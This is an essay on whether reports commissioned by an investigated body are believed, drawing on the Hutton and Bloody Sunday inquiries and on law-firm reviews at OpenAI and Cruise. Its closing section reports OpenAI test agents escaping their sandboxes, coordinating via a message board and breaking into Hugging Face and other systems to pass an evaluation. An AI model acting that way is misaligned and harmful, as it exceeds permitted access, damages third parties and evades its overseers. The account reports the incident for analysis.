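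The people they surveyed were also unusual. They belonged to the AFM's own consumer panel, 81 per cent of them were men, and their average age was 61. One of the three researchers worked for the AFM. The failure was technical and did no visible harm to the general public. The researchers warn that people might react much more strongly if, for example, a health inspectorate failed and patients died. An AI incident could resemble either case. Because outsiders had written the critical report, we can learn little from the study about how people would receive an organisation's confession if nobody else had investigated.

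### Criticism as a tactic

The main objection to treating a critical verdict as proof of honesty is that, if criticism earns trust, authors who want to be trusted will learn to criticise. In the calculations for capture and for self-reports, a critical report was completely convincing only on the assumption that a captured or self-serving author never criticises.

Suppose that captured authors criticise half the time, whatever happened. In 100 investigations, free authors still produce 42 critical reports, but captured authors now produce 20. The chance that the author of a critical report is free falls from 100 per cent to 68 per cent. If captured authors criticised 70 per cent of the time, as often as free ones, the chance that an author was free would be 60 per cent whatever the verdict, the same as before the reader opened the report.

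A captured author can also choose what to criticise. A company might admit that it should have told customers sooner, but not that a manager had ignored a warning. The admission would be true, and readers might credit the company with candour while missing the more serious fault. But it would be unfair to assume that every self-critical report is a tactic. OpenAI has published self-critical accounts of its agents' behaviour, and an honest company would do the same.

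Readers can do better by asking how much an admission damages the company. A captured author would be reluctant to state a fact that exposes the company to lawsuits or contradicts what its chief executive has said in public. Suppose that captured and free authors are equally common, and that when the company is at fault, free authors always make such admissions but captured authors do so only one time in twenty. An author who makes one is then about 95 per cent likely to be free. Even so, a damaging admission can hide a more damaging fact, and an outsider will struggle to judge the damage without knowing what else the company could have disclosed.

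Tactical criticism makes independent commissioning more valuable. If no criticism were tactical, readers might believe a company's critical report on its own, and only an exonerating report would need independent commissioning. Once readers expect some criticism to be tactical, both kinds of report need it. If captured authors criticise half the time but a reader starts out 95 per cent sure that the investigators are free, she will be 96 per cent sure after a critical report and 92 per cent sure after an exonerating one, so the verdict barely affects her trust in them.

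These percentages measure how far a reader would trust an author, not whether the report deserves to be believed. In the original capture example, 58 reports cleared the body. The 18 by free investigators were correct. Captured investigators wrote the other 40 and would have cleared anyone, so they were correct only in the 12 cases where the body was innocent. A reader who dismissed all 58 reports would be wrong about 30 of them. To find out which 30, she would need the evidence behind the reports, or somebody she trusted who had seen it.

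## British inquiries that cleared or blamed the state

Sulitzeanu-Kenan thought the reception of the Hutton report fitted the results of his experiment. It is a good case to check because a judge cleared the government that had appointed him, and pollsters questioned the public within days.

### The Hutton report

David Kelly was a government scientist who specialised in Iraq's biological weapons. In May 2003 he talked to the BBC reporter Andrew Gilligan, who then told listeners that Downing Street had ordered officials to "sex up" a prewar dossier on Iraq's weapons. Gilligan also alleged that the government probably knew the dossier was wrong to claim that Iraqi forces could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In July the Ministry of Defence confirmed Kelly's name to journalists looking for the source, and about a week later he took his own life.

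On 18 July, the day volunteer searchers found David Kelly's body, a minister in Tony Blair's government asked Lord Hutton, one of the country's most senior judges, to investigate. The inquiry had no statutory powers, but Blair and other witnesses still gave evidence. Several public figures argued that Hutton's one-sentence terms of reference let him consider whether the intelligence on Iraq was strong enough to justify a war. In *Report of the Inquiry into the Circumstances Surrounding the Death of Dr David Kelly*, Hutton (2004) explains that he decided they did not, and confined himself to the allegations that had drawn Kelly into the dispute. The minister had set broad terms, but Hutton's narrower reading meant that the inquiry did not address the question many people cared about most.

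It is hard to say how much the public trusted Hutton before he reported. According to Millar's *Found wanting in court of public opinion*, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, had raised no doubts about Hutton's suitability, but that may reflect Howard's hopes for the report more than public opinion. Some evidence of what people expected comes from UNISON's *Young people think government will come out worse from Hutton inquiry* (2003), which describes the trade union's survey of 4,175 people aged 16 to 25 in Reading and Leeds that August. Sixty-five per cent thought the government would come out of the inquiry worse than the BBC, and 31 per cent thought the reverse. The respondents were not typical of the country, but most of them did not expect an exoneration.

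Hutton published his report on 28 January 2004. He called the BBC's allegations "unfounded", found no "dishonourable, underhand or duplicitous" plan to leak Kelly's name, and only mildly rebuked the Ministry of Defence for how it had treated him. He criticised the BBC for broadcasting a serious allegation without proper editorial checks, and for defending the story before its managers had investigated it. The BBC's chairman and director-general both resigned.

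Three polls within a few days asked whether the Hutton report was a whitewash. The results appear in The Independent's *Polls show backlash against Blair after 'whitewash' report*, Millar's article and the news story *Most Brits think Hutton inquiry was a "whitewash"*.

| Poll | Whitewash | Opposite view | How the pollster put the opposite view |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ITV | 55% | 26% | The inquiry was "judicious and balanced" |
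| YouGov for the *Daily Telegraph* | 56% | 34% | The report was a thorough and impartial attempt to find the truth |
| NOP for the *Evening Standard* | 49% | 40% | Disagreed that it was a whitewash |

The wording of the questions may have made some difference. The *Telegraph* question suggested that Hutton's Establishment background had made him favour the government, so it gave people a reason to distrust him along with the accusation. NOP used a plainer question and got a lower figure. But NOP also polled its 521 respondents on the day of publication, when hardly any could have read the 740-page report, so they must have been reacting mainly to its conclusions.

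Hutton's verdict changed few minds about Blair. In the ITV poll, 7 per cent said they now trusted him more, 12 per cent said less, and 73 per cent said their view was unchanged. A scholarly article, *Trust in the news on television*, concludes that the inquiry affected trust in the government more than trust in the BBC, even though Hutton had blamed the BBC. The hearings had shown the public much evidence about how the government worked, and a favourable verdict could not make people forget it.

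Many people still accepted the report's criticisms of the BBC. In the *Telegraph* poll, 72 per cent thought Gilligan had behaved improperly and 62 per cent thought the same of the BBC's governors and managers, compared with 52 per cent for Blair. In *Little comfort for Blair as polls view report as a 'whitewash'*, the political scientist John Curtice (2004) also found wide support for these criticisms, but only 36 per cent of people agreed with Hutton's decision to clear the government over the naming of Kelly. Curtice concluded that the public had decided both sides were at fault and that Hutton had not changed their minds.

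Suspicion of capture alone doesn't easily explain this split. A judge who wanted to please the government would have both cleared its ministers and blamed its accuser, so anyone who thought Hutton was captured had reason to doubt both halves of his report. Many people seem to have accepted the half that matched what they already thought. They may also have had better evidence for the criticism of the BBC, since the hearings had exposed its mistakes and the resignations looked like an admission. Some people did suspect capture. One of the seven people whose reactions the newspaper printed beside Curtice's article complained, "They even picked the judge."

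Curtice said much of the hostility came from supporters of the opposition parties, although a fifth of Labour supporters also considered the report a whitewash.

*Hutton too soft on Government, ministers admit* (McSmith, 2004) reports that ministers and their advisers wished Hutton had included a few criticisms of the government to make his report look more balanced. They seem to have believed that criticism earns trust. Adding criticisms to please them might have made the report more credible, but it would also have made it less honest.

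The verdict settled the argument only briefly. A review in the London Review of Books recalled that the report had looked like a triumph for Blair until commentators read it and saw how partisan it was. More than half of respondents to the ITV poll wanted a judicial inquiry into how the government had taken Britain to war. Blair was also under pressure because American officials had admitted that Iraq's weapons might never turn up. He had rejected calls for another inquiry, but he soon set one up on the pre-war intelligence, under Lord Butler, the former head of the civil service. DW's *Britain to Hold Inquiry into Iraq Intelligence* reported that the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, refused to take part because the inquiry would not examine the political decisions that led to the war. This time, the objection was to the inquiry's scope and came before it had reached a verdict.

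### Two inquiries into Bloody Sunday

On 30 January 1972, British paratroopers shot dead 13 people at a civil rights march in Derry, Northern Ireland, and wounded others, one of whom died months later. Two inquiries examined the killings and reached opposite conclusions. Edward Heath's Conservative government set up the first under Lord Widgery, the most senior judge in England, and Tony Blair's Labour government set up the second under Lord Saville, another senior judge.

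| | Widgery | Saville |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | The government in office during the killings | A later government, from another party |
| Panel | One English judge | An English judge with judges from Canada and Australia |
| Power to compel witnesses | Yes | Yes |
| From appointment to report | 11 weeks, in 1972 | 12 years, from 1998 to 2010 |
| Witnesses heard in person | 114 | More than 900 |
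| Verdict on the soldiers | Largely cleared them | Blamed them |

Both inquiries worked under the same 1921 law, so legal powers do not explain the difference. Widgery mostly chose not to investigate deeply, and he made little use of the about 700 witness statements that civil rights groups had collected. He accepted that the soldiers had come under fire first and strongly suspected that some of the dead had handled guns or bombs, although he thought some of the shooting "bordered on the reckless". Saville's panel found that none of the people the soldiers shot had been threatening to kill or seriously injure anyone, and that many soldiers had knowingly given false accounts. The attorney general had promised Saville's witnesses that their own testimony would not be used to prosecute them, which removed one reason to stay silent.

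There is also direct evidence that Heath, who commissioned Widgery, tried to influence him. Official minutes that came to light in the 1990s show that, before the hearings, Heath reminded him that Britain was fighting a propaganda war in Northern Ireland as well as a military one. The minutes do not prove that this affected Widgery's report, but they show that suspicions of capture had some basis, although the people who held them could not have known about the conversation at the time.

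Irish nationalists rejected Widgery's report immediately, and relatives of the dead campaigned for another inquiry for more than twenty years. When Saville reported, a crowd outside Derry's Guildhall cheered, and the prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that the killings were "unjustified and unjustifiable". Some unionists and representatives of the soldiers thought the report was one-sided or objected to the inquiry's cost, which McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) put at nearly £200 million in the Institute for Government's *Public inquiries*.

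The two inquiries are consistent with conditional credibility, but comparing them cannot show that Saville's report was more credible because it criticised the state. Saville also had far more time and evidence, and a panel that included members from abroad. Widgery was wrong about the most important facts, and many people in Derry had seen the shootings themselves, so they would have had good reason to reject his report whoever had appointed him.

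Saville's report is also a weak example of an inquiry criticising whoever commissioned it. He blamed soldiers who had served under a Conservative government a generation earlier. Blair's government had no responsibility for the killings and was trying to negotiate a peace settlement with nationalists, who wanted a new inquiry. A suspicious unionist could reasonably have thought a critical verdict suited Blair. Most people who welcomed the report did not seem to care, which suggests they were not treating the criticism as proof that Saville had resisted pressure. An AI company's new management could be in Blair's position if it commissioned a review of its predecessors. A harsh report would tell readers little about how the new managers would handle an investigation of themselves.

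### Cases that do not fit

The Saville report found no evidence that ministers in London or Belfast had planned or encouraged the unlawful use of lethal force. Some relatives wanted it to place more blame on senior figures, but they did not dismiss the whole report. An exonerating finding may be easier to accept in a report that also criticises the people whom readers most blame. Hutton's report also cleared some people and criticised others, but those it cleared were the people whom many readers blamed.

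The Franks report of 1983 is closer to a counterexample. Margaret Thatcher's government appointed a committee to examine how it had handled the Falkland Islands before Argentina invaded them. The committee decided that it would not be justified in blaming the government for the invasion. James Callaghan, a former Labour prime minister, accused the committee of whitewashing its own evidence, but the report did not obviously harm the government, and Thatcher won a large majority five months later. Britain had just won the war, so many voters may not have wanted to blame her. That would fit the theory that people believe reports they agree with, although an election is a poor measure of whether voters believed this one.

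Inquiries that criticise the state can be attacked too. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the government had been badly prepared for the pandemic. Williams quotes the economist Paul Johnson, who in 2025 called the inquiry "overblown, overlong, and absurdly expensive". But Johnson was questioning whether it was worth having, and a reader could agree with him and still think its chair was neutral.

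The clearest evidence that appointments matter comes from inquiries that had not yet reached any conclusions. The first two chairs of the child sexual abuse inquiry announced in 2014 stood down within months after victims objected to their links with former politicians. More recently, two candidates to lead the inquiry into grooming gangs withdrew because survivors did not trust them. McKee and colleagues describe both episodes. People who have suffered from a failure seem to care much more about who investigates it than the Winograd survey would suggest. They also have more at stake than an ordinary newspaper reader, and an inquiry that loses their cooperation may struggle to find out what happened.

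These cases are suggestive, but they are weak evidence about inquiries in general. Historians and journalists remember the inquiries that caused controversy. One that cleared some officials and satisfied everyone would probably attract no polls and little comment, so the famous cases may exaggerate how often the public rejects an exoneration. No one has assembled a broad sample of inquiries with polling from before and after each report. The Hutton polls are the best evidence here, but they measured reactions to a single verdict, after months of argument about an unpopular war.

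### High confidence in inquiries as a whole

Surveys about inquiries in general are much more favourable than the Hutton polls. In 2022 the consultancy Crest Advisory asked a sample of the public how confident they were that inquiries "preserve their independence from the government". Sixty-four per cent were confident (17 per cent very and 47 per cent somewhat), 30 per cent were not very confident, and 7 per cent were not confident at all (Clements 2022, *The public's view of public inquiries*). When Crest surveyed people again in 2023, 69 per cent were very or somewhat confident (Clements 2023, *The public's view of public inquiries: 2023 results*).

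Crest described the 2022 sample as representative and said it was repeating a 2021 survey of 1,000 people, but its articles on the later surveys do not give their sample sizes. Williams says that readers need to know more about the sample before they can judge the results. Crest also sells its services to inquiries, and by 2022 had worked with more than half of those then in progress. It therefore has an interest in inquiries looking trustworthy, though that does not make the figures wrong. Most of those who expressed confidence in 2022 were only "somewhat" confident. Many respondents also knew little about inquiries. For example, 28 per cent wrongly believed that an inquiry could send someone to prison.

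The Crest results and the Hutton polls are compatible. They come from different decades, but even if 64 per cent of a single group trusted inquiries in general and 55 per cent considered a particular report a whitewash, only 19 per cent would have to hold both opinions. Those people could consistently think that most inquiries are independent and that one was not. Similarly, the Nerpo readers doubted the judge's exonerating report without losing their trust in judges. In 2004, NOP found that seven in ten people wanted an independent inquiry into the case for war, although half had just dismissed Hutton's report, so they evidently still believed that an inquiry could find the truth.

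People may even express general confidence in inquiries because they believe the ones that criticise the state. The inquiries in the news when Crest ran its later surveys included those into child sexual abuse and the Manchester Arena bombing, which both strongly criticised public bodies. If respondents had reports like these in mind, their answers would not predict how they would receive a report that cleared the state. An AI company therefore cannot assume that people will believe a report clearing it because it appointed a respected outsider to write it.

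### Who should be able to start an inquiry

Flinders (2024) writes in *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* that complaints about ministers' control of inquiries are at least a century old. In 1913 a parliamentary committee with a government majority cleared ministers over their share dealings in the Marconi scandal, and many people doubted the result. When another scandal broke in 1921, the government agreed to an independent inquiry under a judge. Britain's tradition of judge-led inquiries therefore began partly as a response to distrust of the Marconi findings.

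Under the 1921 law, both Houses of Parliament had to vote for an inquiry before it could use the law's powers. The 2005 Act left the decision to ministers alone. Williams thinks the present system works badly, as do McKee and colleagues, but they disagree about whether the decision should stay with ministers alone.

McKee and colleagues would leave the decision to launch an inquiry, which they call "inherently a political one", with ministers, but would help them to make it better. Their main worry is that ministers launch inquiries under pressure, before working out what they want from them. McKee and colleagues recommend a set of standard types of inquiry, which New Zealand has introduced, and fuller guidance than the three short paragraphs on the subject in the government's guide to its own procedures. They warn that a complete overhaul without a strong justification could itself look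 like a cover-up.

Williams argues that the main problem is that ministers can refuse inquiries that ought to happen, and that better guidance would not solve it. The government has agreed to an inquiry into the Omagh bombing of 1998, for example, but not into the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974. Other public bodies may see a pattern of harm but cannot order an inquiry into it. The health service ombudsman could not extend his investigation of a complaint to the wider pattern of deaths in a neonatal unit at a Chester hospital. He said families then waited four more years for a statutory inquiry to begin in earnest.

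Williams proposes a permanent Council of Inquiries to bring together bodies that already collect evidence of public harm, such as the ombudsmen, the Chief Coroner and the hospital regulator. If a case met set criteria and the government failed to act, Parliament could order an inquiry on the council's advice. The criteria would include a systemic problem, a likely failure by a public body and high public concern. Other routes to justice would also have to be exhausted. Ministers could still start their own inquiries. The council would also check whether the government carried out the recommendations of inquiries.

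The plan would end ministers' exclusive power to start inquiries, but it is less specific about who would appoint the chair and set the scope. Independent commissioning requires independence in all three. Williams admits that MPs might lack the information to decide when to act, and that the governing party could use its majority to block an awkward inquiry. The Widgery inquiry supports that concern, because Parliament formally voted for it and Heath still involved himself.

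There is a reasonable case for letting ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry. Campaigners ask for far more inquiries than the state could hold, so somebody has to turn most of them down. McKee and colleagues counted a record 27 inquiries under way across the UK in December 2025, and found that the average cost had risen from £8.2 million in the decade to 2014 to £69.4 million in the following decade. Ministers answer to Parliament and voters for that money, whereas nobody could vote out a council of regulators. Ministers might also be more willing to act on the results of an inquiry they had chosen to hold, but the record offers little support for this, since an official review of 29 past inquiries found that only 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted.

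Members of Williams's council could also have conflicts of interest. He suggests including the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England. An inquiry into deaths at one of those hospitals would probably examine why the inspectors had missed the problem, so the commission could have as much reason as the health minister to avoid an inquiry. But it would be only one of several members, and could leave the decision to the others.

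## Two law-firm reviews paid for by AI companies

A company that wants a respected outsider to investigate it often hires a law firm, much as a minister turns to a judge. OpenAI hired one in December 2023, after its board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back. The firm found nothing that required his dismissal. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company that General Motors controlled, had hired a law firm six weeks earlier, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. That firm condemned the way Cruise's leaders had behaved.

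### WilmerHale and the removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and removed both him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Its public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later OpenAI agreed to rehire him, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

The new board asked two of its members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review. OpenAI (2023) announced that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two lawyers from WilmerHale. Neither member had taken part in dismissing Altman, but both had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, and a finding against him would have reopened the crisis they were there to end.

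WilmerHale was hired to review the events surrounding the dismissal. Its lawyers looked at complaints about management that had reached the old board, and at issues they found themselves. They read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, according to OpenAI's March 2024 announcement. They could not compel anyone to talk. In the announcement, OpenAI said that "many" employees and directors cooperated, but not whether anyone refused.

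Taylor and Summers released a six-paragraph summary, only two paragraphs of which contain findings. WilmerHale found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board, and that the board had acted hastily and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that the board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

This is a narrow exoneration, since a chief executive can behave badly enough to justify dismissal without making it compulsory. WilmerHale also found that the old board's statement accurately gave its reasons, so the directors did doubt Altman's candour. The summary leaves open whether they were right to. It lists several things that did not cause the dismissal, including concerns about product safety and about OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners. The list omits Altman's statements to the board,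 which the directors had complained about.

OpenAI published only the summary. OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) said the lawyers submitted a report that the company did not release. OpenAI's announcement mentions briefings and findings but no written report, which leaves unclear whether a fuller document exists.

On the day it released the summary, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), treated the review's findings as an exoneration, but Gerut's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips* (2024) emphasised the loss of trust.

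Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, continued to criticise him. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024) that May, she said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when directors raised concerns. Taylor and Summers replied that the review had already examined these issues thoroughly, but they had not published the details, so readers could not check who was right. No pollster seems to have asked the public about the review, so it has no equivalent of the Hutton polls.

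### What a lawsuit added

More evidence came out because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, sued it in 2024 for straying from its nonprofit mission. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to hand over documents about Altman's dismissal. That October, according to MLex (2025), a judge upheld an order for OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever to produce a memo about Brockman that the directors had read before they acted.

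*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) covers the May 2026 trial, where Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he considered a pattern of deception by Altman. Other witnesses described Altman resisting the board's oversight and allegedly being dishonest with senior colleagues. Altman blamed misunderstandings and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The jury did not resolve the dispute. It decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late (Piedmont Exedra, *The jury leaves us hanging*).

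WilmerHale may still have reached the right conclusion. Its lawyers had interviewed former directors and may have heard the same accusations, and Sutskever had later supported Altman's return. But the public had to wait more than two years for sworn testimony about what a "breakdown in trust" had meant, and that testimony came from a hostile lawsuit.

Musk also asked the judge to keep the review from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary and that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026). Musk feared that OpenAI would benefit from a law firm's authority, just as Drewry had expected ministers to benefit from a judge's.

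Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly agreed with him. Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. They could not say that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation that the company relied on, because testing that claim would have required a "mini-trial" about the investigation.

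The judge was worried about conclusions that the other side had no fair way to test, not about company-paid reviews in particular. In the same order, and for the same reason, she stopped OpenAI from telling jurors that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring. Nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have cross-examined them.

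### Quinn Emanuel and the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, leaving her with serious injuries.

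Cruise employees briefed several regulators and city officials the next day. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, which appears as "the biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting. Even so, the presenters decided to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. In three meetings, including those with the federal road-safety regulator and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

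Cruise was even less open with journalists. It showed them a clip that ended just before its own car hit the woman, and kept showing it for hours after the full video was available. Its first two written reports to the federal regulator also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars and accused the company of withholding information about what had happened. The next day, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what employees had told regulators, other officials and the media. The firm's remit did not cover whether the cars were safe.

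Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its staff and records. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They did not interview any of the regulators who had accused the company of hiding information. Some workers refused to talk after Cruise laid them off. The lawyers did not learn until after a mass layoff in December that two remote operators had seen parts of the crash. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

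In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel blamed the company's leaders for poor judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm found that the chief executive, the chief operating officer and the chief legal officer were disengaged from the response to the worst crash in Cruise's history. It also found that the legal department had left a paralegal mainly responsible for the federal crash reports, with little supervision.

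Quinn Emanuel was less critical of Cruise's intent, finding that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had deliberately misled regulators. Cruise had sent the full video to the federal regulator within hours and played it successfully to the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it. The lawyers thought it implausible that employees would hide from one agency what they had just given to another.

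That is a reasonable argument, but the report contains evidence against it. Two senior employees were relieved that the DMV did not notice the dragging, and Cruise did not send the DMV the full video for another ten days. Before the briefings, a vice president asked for a version of the video that stopped when the woman landed in front of the car, although the lawyers concluded that nobody showed it to regulators. A Cruise employee said he had offered to play the full video for an analyst at the Utilities Commission, but the analyst swore that the employee had made no such offer. Quinn Emanuel thought internal messages supported the employee, but never interviewed the analyst.

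The finding is also worded inconsistently. The lawyers mostly claimed only that the evidence did not prove employees meant to deceive regulators, but near the end they made the stronger claim that it "shows Cruise's intent was to disclose the material facts".

Exponent, an engineering consultancy, investigated why the car had moved. A public board did the same kind of technical work after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise attached Exponent's report as an appendix, with redactions to protect confidential business information. The public therefore received the lawyers' full account of how people had behaved, but only part of the engineers' account of the car's behavior. An AI company would probably want to redact similar technical details, which outsiders would need in order to check its explanation.

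Cruise published the report on 25 January 2024. On 12 January, a judge at the Utilities Commission had ordered it to submit the report with its proposed settlement by the end of the month. Cruise might have published the report anyway, but its choice was no longer entirely free, so it deserves only some credit.

### Whether the criticism restored trust

The press again read the same findings differently. Michigan Public (2024) called the report "scathing", but SiliconANGLE's headline, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024), led with the finding that favoured the company. SFist's *Cruise Offers Mea Culpa In Form of Third-Party Report on October 2* (2024) presented publication as part of an effort to rebuild the company's brand, and Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning* (2024) linked it to Cruise's wish to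 return its cars to the road.

IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self-Driving Taxi Accident* reported Cruise's admission that it had not met regulators' "justifiable expectations". But Cruise's announcement first dwelt on the hit-and-run driver and described its own car's collision with the woman as unavoidable, before mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel had just criticised the company's leaders for concentrating on the other driver and neglecting everything else.

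Publishing the full report at least let outsiders disagree with it. Dan Luu, a software engineer, thought that much of the conduct it condemned was normal in technology companies, and probably more open than at most large ones. Whether or not he was right, outsiders could not examine WilmerHale's work this way, because only six paragraphs about it were published.

The authorities did not treat the report as final. Cruise had already recalled the software in 950 cars. It faced a possible fine of $1.5 million in California and had offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. The Utilities Commission's judge rejected Cruise's request for mediation and told it to produce a witness with first-hand knowledge of the report, so the commission evidently planned to question the findings before relying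 on them.

In September 2024 the federal road-safety regulator announced a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. Companies sometimes make admissions to avoid a trial, so this does not prove that Quinn Emanuel was wrong about every employee. But the admission fits badly with Quinn Emanuel's explanation that Cruise's lawyers had misunderstood what the federal reports required. A reader who trusted the whole Quinn Emanuel report because of its harsh criticism would have trusted its finding on intent too much.

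Cruise never resumed its driverless service in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. There is no sign that the report's criticism of Cruise won back much trust from the authorities, though they might have treated the company more harshly without it.

The criticism also harmed the people who had commissioned the report less than it might seem. By the time the report came out, the chief executive had resigned and 11 employees involved in the regulatory briefings had left. General Motors and the remaining managers could accept severe criticism of their predecessors, much as Blair's government had little to fear from setting up an inquiry into soldiers who had served under Heath. On the other hand, the report found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the briefings. That finding was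 bound to interest prosecutors, so lawyers who only wanted to please their client would have had good reason to leave it out.

### Who held the six powers

| Power | WilmerHale review | Quinn Emanuel review |
|---|---|---|
| Starting it | OpenAI's new board | Cruise and General Motors, a day after the DMV suspended the permit |
| Appointing investigators | Taylor and Summers | Cruise and General Motors |
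| Setting scope | Taylor and Summers, though the lawyers could add issues | Cruise and General Motors, largely following the regulators' accusations |
| Obtaining evidence | The lawyers, with OpenAI's cooperation | The lawyers, with unlimited access inside Cruise but no power over outsiders |
| Controlling publication | OpenAI, which released a summary | Cruise, though a judge had ordered it to file the report |
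| Paying | OpenAI | Cruise and General Motors |

The companies held nearly all the powers in both cases. The biggest difference was that a public authority had limited Cruise's choice about publication. Regulators also indirectly influenced the scope of Cruise's review, because a report that ignored their accusations would have been useless to the company.

The two reviews resemble the exonerating and critical conditions of the Nerpo experiment, but they are much weaker evidence about what makes a report credible. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's readers saw verdicts of similar length about the same events, whereas OpenAI published six paragraphs about a boardroom dispute and Cruise published 195 pages about an injured pedestrian. Regulators had already accused Cruise in public, so hardly anyone would have believed a report that cleared it completely. Nobody measured whether readers trusted Quinn Emanuel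 more than WilmerHale, and if they did, they might have been responding to the evidence they could see rather than to the criticism.

### Whom the lawyers work for

A law firm works for its client, whereas a judge leading a public inquiry reports to the public as well as to the minister. American lawyers must use independent judgement and give their client candid advice, but they must also keep the client's information confidential. WilmerHale could therefore have been completely frank with Taylor and Summers and still had no right to correct their summary in public if it thought they had left out something important.

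Attorney-client privilege adds to the client's control by letting it keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. Whoever claims privilege must show that it applies, a rule the Delaware courts followed in a dispute over Tesla's records. If it does apply, the company decides whether to give it up. Quinn Emanuel marked its report as privileged, but Cruise chose to publish it.

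Privilege makes it harder to interpret the reports that companies do publish. If a company can read its lawyers' findings before deciding what to release, it can publish the flattering ones and withhold the rest. The published reports would then be too favourable on average. Hiring honest, reputable investigators does not solve this problem, because the company chooses what to publish after they have finished.

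There are decent reasons for working this way. Employees may speak more freely to lawyers who can keep their answers confidential, and directors may ask harder questions if they don't expect the answers to be published. A company that publishes a privileged report also risks having to give its opponents in court the interviews and notes behind it, so even an honest board has a reason to prefer a summary.

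Speed also matters, because OpenAI's directors could not wait years to decide whether to keep their chief executive. Each firm took about three months, whereas the Saville Inquiry took 12 years. Taylor defended the choice of WilmerHale by pointing to its lawyers' extensive experience, and the committee said it had given them the authority and resources they needed. Quinn Emanuel called its work an "internal review" and listed its limitations, including that it had not interviewed regulators.

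These are good arguments for letting a board hire lawyers to advise it, but much weaker reasons for the public to accept the lawyers' conclusions, because the confidentiality that helps the board also prevents outsiders from checking those conclusions. A company could reduce this problem by promising, before the lawyers start work and it learns what they find, to publish their full report.

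## OpenAI's reports on its own failures

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI published a series of reports on its own AI agents. It decided what went into them and published them under its own name, whereas the WilmerHale and Quinn Emanuel findings at least carried the name of an outside firm. The most important report concerned an incident that July, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems and nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week.

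### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access. It left out many of the safeguards it applies to customers' models, to see what the models could do without them. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a highly persistent research model that it never meant to release. The research model ran 95 per cent of the agents, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

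The agents exploited unknown weaknesses in the software around them, reached the internet and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. OpenAI let two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, examine part of the evidence. According to Redwood, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to do this. A few refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

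In its technical report, OpenAI said the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents also misused a Modal customer's application on that company's cloud, and an account at another service that OpenAI did not name. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected.

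| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message asking other agents for help. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but advise that the run can continue. |
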